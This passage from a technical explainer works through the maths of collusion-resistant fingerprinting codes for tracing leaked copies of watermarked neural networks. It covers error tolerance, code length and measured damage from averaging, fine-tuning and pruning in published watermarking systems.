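The constants are also very large. For 1,000 recipients, coalitions of five and a 1% chance of any false accusation, the explicit formula gives about 136 million marks even with no errors. That version also aims to catch every colluder, one after another, as content such as a television series is released. Still, the figure shows that the proof is far from providing a code that anyone could put in a model.

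Decoys may also work less well in neural networks than in the proofs, which assume that damage falls equally on decoys and on real marks that the colluders share. Merging the colluders' copies might damage the two differently, even if the colluders cannot tell them apart. If every copy gives the same answer to a decoy trigger, the developer can train that answer once, before making the individual copies. All copies would then store it in the same weights, so it should survive averaging well. The developer has to add the real marks to each copy separately, so most of the errors could fall on them. The developer would therefore need to measure errors in decoys and real marks separately.

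### Tolerating values that nobody held

For marks with many states, *Robust parent-identifying codes and combinatorial arrays* (Barg and Kabatiansky, 2011) studies IPP codes that still identify a colluder with certainty when some marks take values that no colluder holds.

The traceability code described earlier, in which any two codewords agree in at most one place, gives a simple example. Suppose the code has $L$ marks and five colluders can write arbitrary values in $e$ of them. They must copy the other $L-e$ from their own codewords, so one colluder matches at least a fifth of these. An innocent recipient matches at most five of the copied marks, one for each colluder, and at most all $e$ of the arbitrary ones. The nearest codeword still belongs to a colluder if

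$$\frac{L-e}{5}>5+e,\qquad\text{or}\qquad L>25+6e.$$

The code therefore needs six more marks for each arbitrary mark it tolerates. A code with 62 marks, each with 67 possible states, serves 4,489 recipients and tolerates six arbitrary marks, or just under 10%. The tolerated share stays below one in six at any code length.

This guarantee holds even if the colluders know the codebook and choose all six values to match a victim's. An image classifier with 100 labels has enough states for such a code, but the guarantee holds only if the colluders cannot change a seventh mark.

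### Whether the measured damage is within these limits

The best evidence comes from marks that the tracer reads directly from the weights. In the DeepMarks experiments, the tracer correctly identified every coalition of up to five colluders, even after fine-tuning or pruning, so few, if any, of the marks the colluders shared can have changed. However, the networks were small.

Other systems are less reliable. In *AquaLoRA*'s test of averaged image generators, 3% to 4% of the bits that both copies shared came out wrong, which is above the 1.3% limit. A tracer who can collect many images may be able to average out these errors. Among the audio systems, mixing often changed shared bits in VoiceMark but almost never in AudioSeal.

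Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González measured violation rates for the 2023 digit classifier, which allows a more direct comparison. The table uses these as error rates to show what each remedy would require. The last column uses the estimate $1/(1-2v)^2$, which is derived from the colluders' average scores and is not a proven guarantee.

| Two averaged copies | Error rate | Repeats of each mark to get below 1.3% | Increase in length, proven code for any rate below one half | Increase in length, estimate for Tardos's code |
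|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further attack | 4.3% | 3 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Fine-tuning | 15.1% | 7 | 4.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Pruning | 31.7% | more than 30 | 56 times | 7.5 times |

Without repetition, all three rates exceed the 1.3% limit. Repetition works only if the repeats fail independently, which is doubtful when a single merger damages them all. The rates are well below one half, so the code with the most decoys can in theory tolerate them.

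The comparison slightly overstates the error rate for marks that are bits. The classifier has ten labels, and a random answer would differ from both colluders' labels 81% of the time, so a rate of 4.3% suggests that averaging scrambled about 5.3% of the triggers. A scrambled bit is right half the time, so the error rate for shared bits would be about 2.7%, which is still twice the limit.

Code length is the greater obstacle. Even without repeats or the higher threshold, the code that tolerates 1.3% errors needs 150,000 marks for 1,000 recipients and coalitions of five. BlackCATT used 250 triggers, and the largest language-model experiment put 24,576 secret questions in one model. With codes this short, the developer has no proof that the tracer will catch a coalition and has to rely on measured success rates. The bound on false accusations still applies, even with 250 triggers, if the developer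 keeps the threshold high and the colluders know nothing about the innocent recipients' marks.
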